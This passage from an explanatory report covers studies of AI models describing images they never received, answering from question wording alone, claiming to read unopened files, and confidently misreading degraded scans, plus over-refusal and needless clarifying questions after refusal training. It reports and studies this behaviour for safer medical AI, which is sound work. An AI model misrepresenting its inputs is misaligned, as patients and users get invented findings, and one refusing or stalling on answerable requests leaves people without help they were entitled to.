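MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy it kept without the images, was 71%. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

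Some of that is luck, because MicroVQA offers five options per question and random guessing would score 20%, a third of what GPT-5.1 achieved with the images. On a yes-or-no benchmark, guessing would score 50%. But 43.8% is far above the 20% expected from guessing on MicroVQA, so the wording of the questions must give away many of the answers.

To test how well a model could answer from the wording of the questions alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it scored higher than every leading image-reading model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled real X-ray readings.

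Questions that can be answered without the image are hard to filter out cleanly. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question in MicroVQA that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240 of 1,042. GPT-5.1's accuracy on those was 15.4%, below chance. This score doesn't show that the model can't read microscope images, because the procedure keeps only questions on which its guess from the text was wrong, so any remaining reliance on the text lowers the score. The procedure also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, and three models choosing at random would together eliminate about half of the questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores to compare those three models, not as absolute measures.

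A more direct test is to change the image and keep the question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with eight openly available systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They swapped the X-ray for another patient's, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. A model that reads the image should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. So they took the answers that had been correct and calculated

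image use = share changed after the opposite-answer swap − share changed after the same-answer swap

A model that reads the image perfectly would score 100, and one that ignores it would score zero. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its answers after the opposite swap and 22.3% after the same-answer swap, so it scored about 31. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question and scored zero. Mistral-Small-4-119B, the largest of the eight, scored 1.4 because its answers changed about equally often after either swap.

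Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this. A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3% overall, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on the part of the test in which every finding was present, where a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the X-rays or replaced them with a photograph of a cat or random noise. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about a finding when there was no image, 86% when it got the cat and 45% when it got the noise. A developer who tested only for missing images would have concluded that this model needs no gate. All the answers Gemma did give about the cat or the noise were "no", as were those of the two other general or medical models that normally used the image. The bias toward disease in Gemini's invented diagnoses is therefore not universal. It may depend on the form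 of the question, with open requests for a diagnosis leading models to name a disease and yes-or-no questions leading them to falsely rule one out.

### Images that get worse step by step

Most bad images in practice still show something. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) examined what happens as an image gradually deteriorates. They started with clean medical images that MedGemma, the model from the masked-skin experiment, had interpreted correctly and confidently. They then added blur or noise in 14 steps, ending with an entirely black image, so each case had 15 versions including the original. At each step, the model chose from a fixed list of answers that included "I don't know".

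They considered the model as a whole unreliable from the first step at which the share of cases it still answered confidently and correctly fell to what a program could score by always giving the same answer. This limit was 50% for the radiology set, which had 128 questions split evenly between yes and no, and 18.5% for the skin set, in which the largest class made up 64 of the 346 images. An answer counted as confident if its entropy was below 0.30, which for a yes-or-no question requires a probability of about 91% or more for one answer.

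| Images | Damage | Step at which the limit was reached | Cases still answered | Cases answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photos | Noise | 4 | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Retina photos | Blur | 7 | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 3 | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 5 | 100% | 65.0% |
| Radiology images | Noise | 8 | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology images | Blur | 7 | 86.7% | 19.5% |

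Hao and Floresca use "mirage rate" to mean the share of cases the model still answered. This is broader than Asadi's meaning, because a damaged image may still contain enough to answer from. For the noisy radiology images, the model still answered two-thirds of all cases correctly at the limit. The share answered wrongly is a better guide to harm, and it was by far the highest for skin lesions, where the model never abstained.

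The low rate for blurred retina photos depends on how the limit is set. With a different method, it rises from 16.0% to 71.9%. The model's abstentions also depended on where "I don't know" appeared in the list of answers. When it came last, MedGemma chose it for all 256 black retina images. When Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, MedGemma never chose it for a black image. A developer who tested only the first order would have concluded that the model could recognize a black image.

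These results cover one model. Hao and Floresca also tried LLaVA-Med and Ovis, another small model, but both gave nearly the same answer every time, even on clean images, which left too few correct cases to track.

The model's confidence was only a partial warning. For noisy skin images at the limit, the model was typically less confident when it was wrong than when it was right. But past the limit, 78.5% of its wrong answers about blurred skin images still counted as confident.

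A larger 2026 benchmark, MedQ-Deg, found a similar pattern. According to Hao and Floresca, it tested 40 medical models on seven types of imaging, with levels of damage that radiologists helped set. As the images got worse, accuracy fell sharply, while confidence stayed high or even rose. MedQ-Deg measures confidence by how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and it does not let the model abstain. A model that falls back on a default answer will therefore look more confident as the image gets worse. MedGemma had such a default in Hao and Floresca's experiment. When shown a black picture in place of each of the 346 skin lesions, it always chose the first diagnosis on the list, actinic keratosis (a rough patch that can turn into cancer), so a gate that relied on consistency would have released all 346 answers.

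### Masked lesions and replaced mammograms

The masked skin photos fall between a damaged image and a missing one, since the skin is visible but the lesion is not. MedGemma-4B usually gave a diagnosis anyway, unless Wang and colleagues had it describe the lesion first. That longer prompt also made its diagnoses of unmasked photos more accurate, so it did more than make the model refuse more often. They found that with the longer prompt, the model gave 30% to 40% more weight to the image while writing its reply.

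They also found that the part of MedGemma that processes images identifies skin diseases better on its own than the complete model does, by about 10 percentage points on average. The model evidently contains useful information about the picture that doesn't always affect its answer, which would explain why changing the prompt can help so much.

But asking for a description first does not always work. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini to describe the image before giving a diagnosis, and Gemini described an image that did not exist. A model may detect a masked photo more easily than a missing one because the visible obstruction conflicts with a made-up description.

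In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small models would reject an image that was useless for the task. They asked for two standard readings of a mammogram (a breast X-ray): breast density and the BI-RADS category, a code for how suspicious the findings are. Then they replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank gray image, or left it out. Each question offered "none of the above", which was the correct choice in all three situations.

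| Model | BI-RADS: rejected real mammograms | BI-RADS: rejected useless or missing images | Density: rejected real mammograms | Density: rejected useless or missing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0% | 75.3% |

Qwen2-VL rejected more of the useless images than any other model, but on the BI-RADS task it also rejected most of the real mammograms. InternVL3 was much better at distinguishing the two, but it assigned the correct BI-RADS category to only about 8% of real mammograms. A model can therefore be good at detecting that a mammogram is missing and still be unable to read one.

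The BI-RADS scoring is a little harsh. Category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging, so a model that chose it for a blank image would have been half right, but Nam and colleagues counted it as a failure. Breast density has no such category, and MedGemma still gave a density reading for 87% of the useless or missing images.

On the BI-RADS questions, MedGemma rated its confidence in its chosen category at about 95 out of 100 even when there was no mammogram, so its confidence did not help identify the missing image either. Reordering the options and adding a few changed 40% to 99% of the answers, depending on the model and task. This fits what happened when Hao and Floresca moved the "I don't know" option.

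### Looking for signs inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal a problem with an input even when its answer doesn't. Researchers look for signs of this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the network computes as it processes the input.

Hao and Floresca trained probes to predict whether MedGemma would answer or abstain at the limit. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.994 for the retina and radiology images. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen answered case higher than a randomly chosen abstention, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There was nothing to predict for skin lesions because the model never abstained.

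Those high values show how well the probes predicted whether the model would abstain, not whether it should have. A perfect probe of this kind would identify only the cases in which the model was about to abstain anyway, and it would let through every confident mistake. For use in a gate, the probes would have to be trained on labels that record whether the answer was right or whether the image could support one.

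Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Mirage Probes*. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers were the same and similarly worded, they labeled the reply with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labeled the reply with the image as properly based on the image. They then trained probes on the model's internal activity while the image was present to distinguish the two kinds of reply.

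Simple probes given one reply at a time were right 57% to 81% of the time on balanced sets, where chance is 50%. Probes that compared two matched replies, one of each kind, did much better, up to 97%. A gate in daily use has only one reply to judge, so the lower figures apply. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may read an X-ray properly, find it normal, and give the same answer it would have guessed without the image.

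Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, as it might when a question contains enough clues. In the other, it builds something like an internal picture and answers from that. They base this on how well the probes worked on different benchmarks, and leave the causal test to future work. If they are right, removing clues from questions would reduce only the first kind.

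Another check is to compare the model's replies with and without the image, which requires no access to the model's internals. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system built on this idea, which also compared different types of data, had a mirage rate of zero, although its component models all produced mirages. Such a system has to run the model at least twice per question. It also has to avoid rejecting a normal scan just because the model would have guessed "normal" without seeing it.

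### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. A model in training sees an image, a question and the correct answer, and it incurs a loss that grows as the probability it gave to that answer shrinks. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

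*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* is entropy, used here as a measure of how uncertain the answer *A* is. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when a model knows only the question *Q*, and the second is what remains when it also knows the image *V*. The difference is the information that the image adds.

Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the second term is zero. If yes and no are equally common, ignoring the image adds 1 bit to the loss per question. If 95% of the answers to that kind of question are no, ignoring the image adds only 0.29 bits, because always answering "no" is nearly always right. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to use the image when the answer can usually be guessed from the question. More training data of the same kind would not change this.

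The second part of the explanation is a gap in the training data. If every training question comes with the right image, no example shows the model what to do when the image is missing or wrong, and the model is never rewarded for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model instead answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. Medical images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy, which would explain Gemini's tendency to report serious disease.

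The first part follows from the mathematics, but the second rests on an assumption about how a model behaves in situations it was never trained for. The second part also can't apply equally to every model. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when given no image, so its developers may well have trained it on such cases.

### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between the image-processing part and the language model, using the correct image for a question and four wrong ones. Each image *k* gets a score *s*ₖ for how well it matches the question, and the loss is

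−log [*e*^(*s*₀/0.2) / (*e*^(*s*₀/0.2) + *e*^(*s*₁/0.2) + … + *e*^(*s*₄/0.2))]

where *s*₀ is the score of the correct image. If the scores are all equal, the loss is log 5, or 1.61. If the correct image scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, it falls to 0.43. The model can lower this loss only by distinguishing the images.

The second stage trains the model on 3,000 questions, each paired with four different images. The model learns to give the correct answer when the image is the correct one, and to respond that it can't answer from this picture when the image is black, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind.

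Ahmed and colleagues used TIDE to train 15 versions of ten openly available models. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions, again with four images per question. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images, and afterward for 2.9% to 18.1%. The mirage rate also fell, from 38.0% to 5.2%, on a separate benchmark whose wrong images came from a different procedure.

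The rates before and after are both probably too high. An AI judge decided what counted as a mirage, and people who checked a sample of replies agreed with only about 60% of its positive verdicts. But they ranked the versions they checked in the same order as the judge did.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show where the improvement came from.

| Image | Undesired reply | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
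|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the right kind remained the hardest in all 15 versions. A model can recognize a black picture without reading the question, and it can usually tell a street scene from a chest X-ray easily. To reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to notice that a particular detail in the question is missing from the image. Human annotators also disagreed most often about these cases. Some mix-ups can't be detected from the image and question. If the question is whether the lungs are clear, a model can answer it from another patient's X-ray, but the answer will describe the wrong person. Only a check of the patient's identity can catch this, as with blood drawn from the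 wrong patient.

TIDE makes the model refuse more questions about good images. Suppose 1,000 people each send a photo and 20 arrive black. Going by the table, TIDE would prevent about 15 mirages, but refusals of good photos would rise from about 25 to 145. A simple program that detects black images would stop all 20 without the extra refusals. TIDE makes more sense where wrong images are common, or where a mirage does much more harm than a refusal. Some of the extra refusals also replace wrong answers, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only about half of the test questions right with the correct image, and its overall accuracy hardly changed with TIDE.

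Refusal rates are hard to predict. They ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random starting point. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of questions about good images, and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. A developer can adjust the balance between refusals and mirages after training. Ahmed and colleagues cut refusals in one run from 29% to 10% by making the first word of a refusal less likely, but mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

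Most of the benefit seems to come from the second stage. The first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. On the questions that Ahmed and colleagues used during development, the second stage alone lowered the rate to 6.1% with 22% refusals, and both stages together lowered it to 6.0% with 29% refusals. The mathematical argument for the first stage is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to a slightly different loss. When they trained a model with that loss, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

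They also varied the training examples. Training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model only on its own good scans could make it less likely to notice a bad one. Adding black images fixed the problem only for black images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about good images left the rate at 77.3%, which suggests that a general habit of refusing doesn't carry over to bad images. Training on randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as training on carefully chosen ones.

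When Ahmed and colleagues blurred good images, the refusal rate of the model with only second-stage training rose from 22% to 75%, although none of the training images had been deliberately blurred. The training seems to carry over to degraded images, but this doesn't show that the model started refusing at the point where its answers became unreliable.

### What developers test, and what is known about current models

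Anthropic tests its models for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model misrepresents what it has been given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the task requires a tool the model doesn't have, such as one for running code, reading a file or querying a database. In the other, the prompt refers to missing material, such as an attachment. These prompts cover a wider range of missing inputs than Phantom-0, which tests only images.

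*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on the prompts about unavailable tools. If that is the share of prompts the model handled properly, it failed on about one in ten. That is too many to rely on the model alone, because an AI agent that claims to have read a file it couldn't open can cause errors in every later step of a task. The surrounding software can detect whether the file opened, so it should check too.

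The published mirage rates may not apply to newer models. Most of the studies used small open models, and even the largest systems in Phantom-0 predate Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose system cards appeared in September 2026. Larger models may do better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, Ahmed and colleagues measured mirage rates of 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% for models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters before any extra training. But Mistral-Small-4-119B, which is larger than all of these, hardly used its images, and Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than an older one.

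An operator can measure the rate directly in the product people will use by running a few hundred real requests with the attachments removed and everything else left in place, including any automatic line that says a file is attached. Even if 300 such requests produce no mirages, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. The operator should also run the same requests with their attachments, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

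## Handling ambiguous and incomplete requests

A blurred photo and a vague question both leave a model short of information, but the person who asked the question can often supply the missing information in a sentence. A second photo through a cloudy lens will be as bad as the first, whereas a parent who asks about a dose of medicine probably knows the child's weight or can find it out. Asking for clarification is therefore the obvious response to an ambiguous input, but it is hard to decide when to ask and what to ask about.

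Ambiguity is also harder to detect. A program can measure blur without knowing what the user wants, but it can find a missing fact only if it takes into account what the answer depends on. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. If *F*(*P*, *Q*) is the set of answers to question *Q* that follow from the facts *P*, the question is answerable when

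|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1

that is, when exactly one answer follows. A fact is essential if removing it leaves no answer or more than one.

Requiring a request to include all the relevant information works well for school mathematics, but almost no everyday request would pass, because people almost always leave something out. A more practical test is whether the plausible readings of a request lead to answers that differ enough to matter. For example, a question about a medicine's dose can omit the patient's weight if the patient is an adult taking a standard tablet, but not if the patient is a child, whose dose may depend on it.

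### One request, four responses

Suppose a parent writes, "How much of this medicine can I give my five-year-old?" and the correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

The model could take 18 kg as typical for the child's age and answer 270 mg. But if this child weighs only 14 kg, she gets 19 mg per kilogram, almost 30% too much. The parent can correct the assumed weight only if the reply includes it.

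The system could instead give a dose for each possible weight: 210 mg at 14 kg, 270 mg at 18 kg and 330 mg at 22 kg. This works best when a request has few possible readings. If the parent had added that the girl weighs 40, without a unit, there would be only two possible doses, 600 mg for 40 kg and about 270 mg for 40 pounds, and pounds would be far more likely given her age. But if the syrup also comes in two strengths, there are four possible volumes to pour, and a tired parent can easily pick the wrong one.

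The model could ask, "What does she weigh, in kilograms or pounds, and what strength is printed on the bottle?" Mentioning the units matters because a parent asked only for the weight might answer "40" without a unit. Asking fails if the parent has no scale or has already left the conversation.

Finally, it could defer to a pharmacist. The pharmacist would also need the child's weight, so this mostly moves the question to someone else. Deferring makes more sense when the parent can't judge the missing fact, such as whether the child's liver disease changes the dose.

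### Whether models notice the gap

The best-known test of this, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), opens with a similar example, in which an owner asks about a 5 mg/kg prescription without giving the dog's weight. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never abstained on patient cases with missing details. Larger versions of the same model did no better. In one openly documented family of models, abstention on questions with missing context got worse when the developers fine-tuned on example conversations, perhaps because few of the examples were incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues proposed a similar cause for mirages.

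Training models to reason at length seems to make them less likely to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, often after inventing the missing fact. Fan and colleagues removed one necessary number from 582 grade-school math problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 3,200 tokens (pieces of words) per incomplete problem, compared with 1,200 for the complete versions, yet abstained on only 16.5%. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, wrote about 200 and abstained on 46.9%. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 55.7%, so the weakness depends on how developers train the reasoning.

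Reasoning models often detect that a question lacks necessary information but answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained a Qwen model on questions with missing facts. Its abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, but its written reasoning identified missing information in 77.8% of cases. The model therefore detected the problem and still answered for at least 14% of the questions.

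Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before it starts solving. If the verdict is no, it must stop there. With this training, the model abstained almost every time it had detected a gap. The main part of the reward is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete question. Let *p* be the probability that a fact is missing and *c* the model's chance of being right if none is. The expected rewards are

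abstain: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

answer: (1 − *p*) × *c*

so abstaining pays only when *p* is above (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c*). For a model that always solves complete questions, this is two-thirds. That may suit math problems, but it is far too high for a drug dose. If an unsupported answer cost 3 points instead of nothing, the threshold would fall to one-third.

In *CLEAR* (2026), a test of 17 models on medical questions, most models abstained more when prompted to reason step by step. This is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduces abstention, because training also changes a model's learned preferences, which prompting does not.

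### Multiple-choice tests and real conversations

Medical tests of abstention give very different results depending on how they offer the option to abstain. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that deletes the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and adds the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a similar test of four recent models, which removed the patient's description and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The models picked another option only 10% to 20% of the time.

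Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that such an option might be there and to choose it if appropriate, which probably explains part of the difference. The option's wording also sounds like a correct answer, while "I abstain" sounds like giving up. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and Gupta, 2026) likewise found that offering an explicit way to abstain had far more effect than altering the question. The results of these tests therefore depend on the list of options as much as on the model, and a parent typing into a chat box provides no list. Deleting the correct answer also doesn't test ambiguity, since no further fact from the patient would make the remaining options right.

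In the main experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had AI judges decide whether each reply was too confident given what remained. Judges from companies other than the tested model's developer rated 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies as too confident, compared with 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model than the others. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it rated only 14% as too confident.

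The true rates may be higher. In a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges rated 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent doctors rated 52% and 70% that way. The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 shortened conversations behind that sample, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, an obvious sign of missing text that the parent's question about a dose doesn't have. Fourteen of the 33 could still be answered.

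### Asking a useful question

Letting a model ask questions does not by itself make it more accurate. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into simulated consultations. The model started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and on each turn it could either ask a question or choose a diagnosis or treatment. A second program answered its questions from the patient's full record. Accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the same models had to answer immediately, and in most cases the models asked no questions.

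Li and colleagues then added a separate step in which the model explained what information it had and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. The model did this three times, and the system asked another question if the average rating was too low. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on the larger of their two question sets.

| What GPT-3.5 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Opening details only, no questions allowed | 45.6% |
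| Opening details, free to ask | 42.2% |
| Opening details, with the best confidence step | 50.2% |
| The full record from the start | 55.8% |

Asking with a confidence step recovered about half of the performance lost to missing information. The 22.3% gain that Li and colleagues highlight is relative to the version that asked badly, and the gain over answering immediately was 12.1%. These results come from 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions.

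Much of the trouble came from GPT-3.5's questions, which it often repeated, especially when the record contained no answer. When Li and colleagues removed the repeats and rewrote the dialogue as a plain paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, making it higher than when the model answered immediately. The conversation had contained useful information, but the model had used it poorly.

A system can use a confidence rating to detect that something is wrong, but not to decide what to ask about. *KnowGuard* (2025) criticizes earlier methods on this point and proposes searching for the specific missing evidence. In the dispatch case, a search through the causes of sudden breathlessness could have led to the question about recent medication. Other researchers train models to ask questions. *ALFA* (2025) trains the part that writes the questions, and *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1,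 which rewards a model both for abstaining and for the clarification that follows.

### Decide, ask or defer

Most of these tests group together all replies that don't give an answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) distinguishes asking for more information from deferring to a clinician. The study used 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions and showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each record, for a total of 200 situations. In each one, the model could name a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask or defer.

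The model saw the findings revealed so far, but not what share of the record they made up or whether any remained hidden. Otherwise, it could have chosen to ask simply because it saw that questions were available. It saw the list of unanswered questions only after it chose to ask. It then picked one, received the answer from the record, and had to diagnose or defer.

| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred | Asked with the full record |
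|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when they had the full record, they disagreed in 37 of 50 cases. Patients with the same symptoms could therefore get a diagnosis, a question or a referral, depending on which model their clinic uses. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's extended reasoning and left the other two models at their defaults.

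Qwen asked for more information 80% of the time with a quarter of the record, and still 50% of the time with all of it, when no more information was available. Qwen had no way to detect this, and a doctor with the same list of symptoms might also want a blood test. When Yang and Wu allowed Qwen only to diagnose or abstain, it got 9 of the 50 patients wrong with the full record, so some caution was justified. But a product that behaved this way would keep asking patients for facts they don't have.

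Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen chose good questions by repeating the 105 cases in which it had asked one and something remained to be revealed, this time with a question picked at random. Qwen diagnosed 67.6% of the patients after its own question and 57.1% after the random one. It diagnosed 43.8% correctly after its own question, compared with 38.1% after the random one. Its own questions led to 11 more diagnoses, six right and five wrong. Choosing the question seems to have made Qwen more willing to commit to a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable, though both differences in percentages are small enough to be due to chance. The random question matched Qwen's in 24 cases. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, if a deferral ranks between a right and a wrong diagnosis.

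Qwen also made fewer correct diagnoses when it could ask for information or defer. It made 78 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses in the 200 situations, compared with 105 correct and 32 wrong when it could only diagnose or abstain. Errors fell only in cases with the full record, from nine to two, largely because Qwen so often asked for information that didn't exist. With incomplete records, where asking should have helped, errors rose from 23 to 28.

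The study ran these two comparisons only on Qwen, which could ask just one question, from a ready-made list. The synthetic records also didn't include a correct action for each situation, so the study can't show which model chose best. Still, Qwen asked too much, whereas most of the models in *MediQ* asked too little, so a general instruction to ask more questions would help some models and harm others. A developer has to measure how often a particular model asks when the answer would change the outcome, and how often it asks when the answer would not.

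### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes intended model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. This is close to the practical test above, because the assistant should ask when a wrong assumption would change what it ought to do. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the document's guidelines, which OpenAI allows users and developers to override. A developer can therefore require clarifying questions in a dosing tool or discourage them in a writing aid.

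OpenAI has revised the document since then, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question about a film character who doesn't exist. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes another revision in October 2026 that gave clearer guidance on human intent and side effects and dropped most of the detailed style rules.

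Anthropic relies more openly on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favors good judgment over strict rules and rejects a "refuse-if-in-doubt" style of help. But it accepts firm rules where mistakes are serious enough to make predictable behavior critical. That arguably includes questions about a child's dose. When it is only unclear which *Casino Royale* the user means, the model can give both release dates.

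Neither approach ensures that a model will recognize the ambiguity. Specific instructions seem to help. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by using a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to describe when they should not answer. The prompt caused little increase in needless abstention, though the researchers doubt that it improves the underlying reasoning.

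### The burden of questions

The main objection to clarifying questions is that frequent ones waste the time of people who came for answers. Even a model that detects missing information fairly accurately can ask too many. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests lack a fact that matters, and the model asks a question in 80 of those cases and in 10% of the rest. It then asks 170 questions, 90 of them unnecessary. Users who find that most questions make no difference may start answering carelessly, even when a question does matter. Yang and Wu warn that useless questions can prolong a consultation without improving the decision, and in *MediQ*, repeated questions made the answers worse.

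One approach is for the model to ask a clarifying question only if the possible answers would lead to different advice. For example, if the dose is the same for every plausible patient weight, the model has no reason to ask for the weight. This would remove many needless questions, but the model must first work out the alternatives, and it can't ask about one it doesn't recognize.

The model can also state its assumption and answer at once, so that users only have to write back if the assumption is wrong. This is usually better than asking a question when the request is for a restaurant recommendation or a draft email, because a wrong guess can be corrected with one more message. It is riskier when a parent asks for a dose of children's medicine, since they may read the number, skip the sentence about the child's assumed weight and give the medicine. It is also riskier when an AI agent acts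 before the user has read anything, because the user may discover a wrong assumption only after the agent has deleted their files.

When a question is necessary, the designer can reduce the burden on the user by having the model ask for everything in one message and limiting the number of rounds, as the dermatology program did with its photos. The limit needs a fallback, such as a referral to a pharmacist, or the model will guess after the last round. A dosing app can avoid the conversation by making the child's weight and its unit required fields. Parents who don't know the weight will then have to enter a guess to get past the form, so the form also needs an "I don't know" box.

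## Choosing between answering, flagging and withholding

The input may still be poor after the user has supplied everything they can. The system must then answer, answer with a warning, or withhold the answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm each outcome would do to the person who needs it.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a recognition system that is free to decline. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs *E* and a withheld answer costs *W*. If *p* is the chance that the answer to this particular input is wrong, answering costs *p* × *E* on average, while withholding costs *W*. The system should therefore answer when

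*p* < *W* / *E*

and withhold when *p* is higher. If an error is ten times as bad as a withheld answer, the limit is a 10% chance of error. Only the ratio matters, so the costs can be in dollars, hours or points, as long as both use the same unit.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a system choosing between yes and no should never withhold if *W* is more than half of *E*, because even a coin flip is wrong only half the time.

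### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means letting a model answer some inputs and withhold answers on the rest. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules, describes the usual form: the system gives each prediction a confidence score and releases those above a threshold. The results are measured by coverage, the share of inputs answered, and selective risk, the average loss over the released answers. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate among the released answers.

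A stricter threshold for answering normally lowers both coverage (the share of inputs the system answers) and selective risk (the error rate on those answers). Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows a buyer how much accuracy the system gains by answering less often.

### A thousand scans

Suppose a hospital's model reads 1,000 scans. It misreads 5% of the 900 good scans and 25% of the 100 poor ones. Each error counts as 10 units of harm. The table compares answering for every scan with withholding answers for the poor ones, first when a withheld answer counts as 1 unit and then when it counts as 3 because no repeat scan is possible.

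| Policy | Wrong answers | Error rate | Coverage | Total cost if *W* = 1 | Total cost if *W* = 3 |
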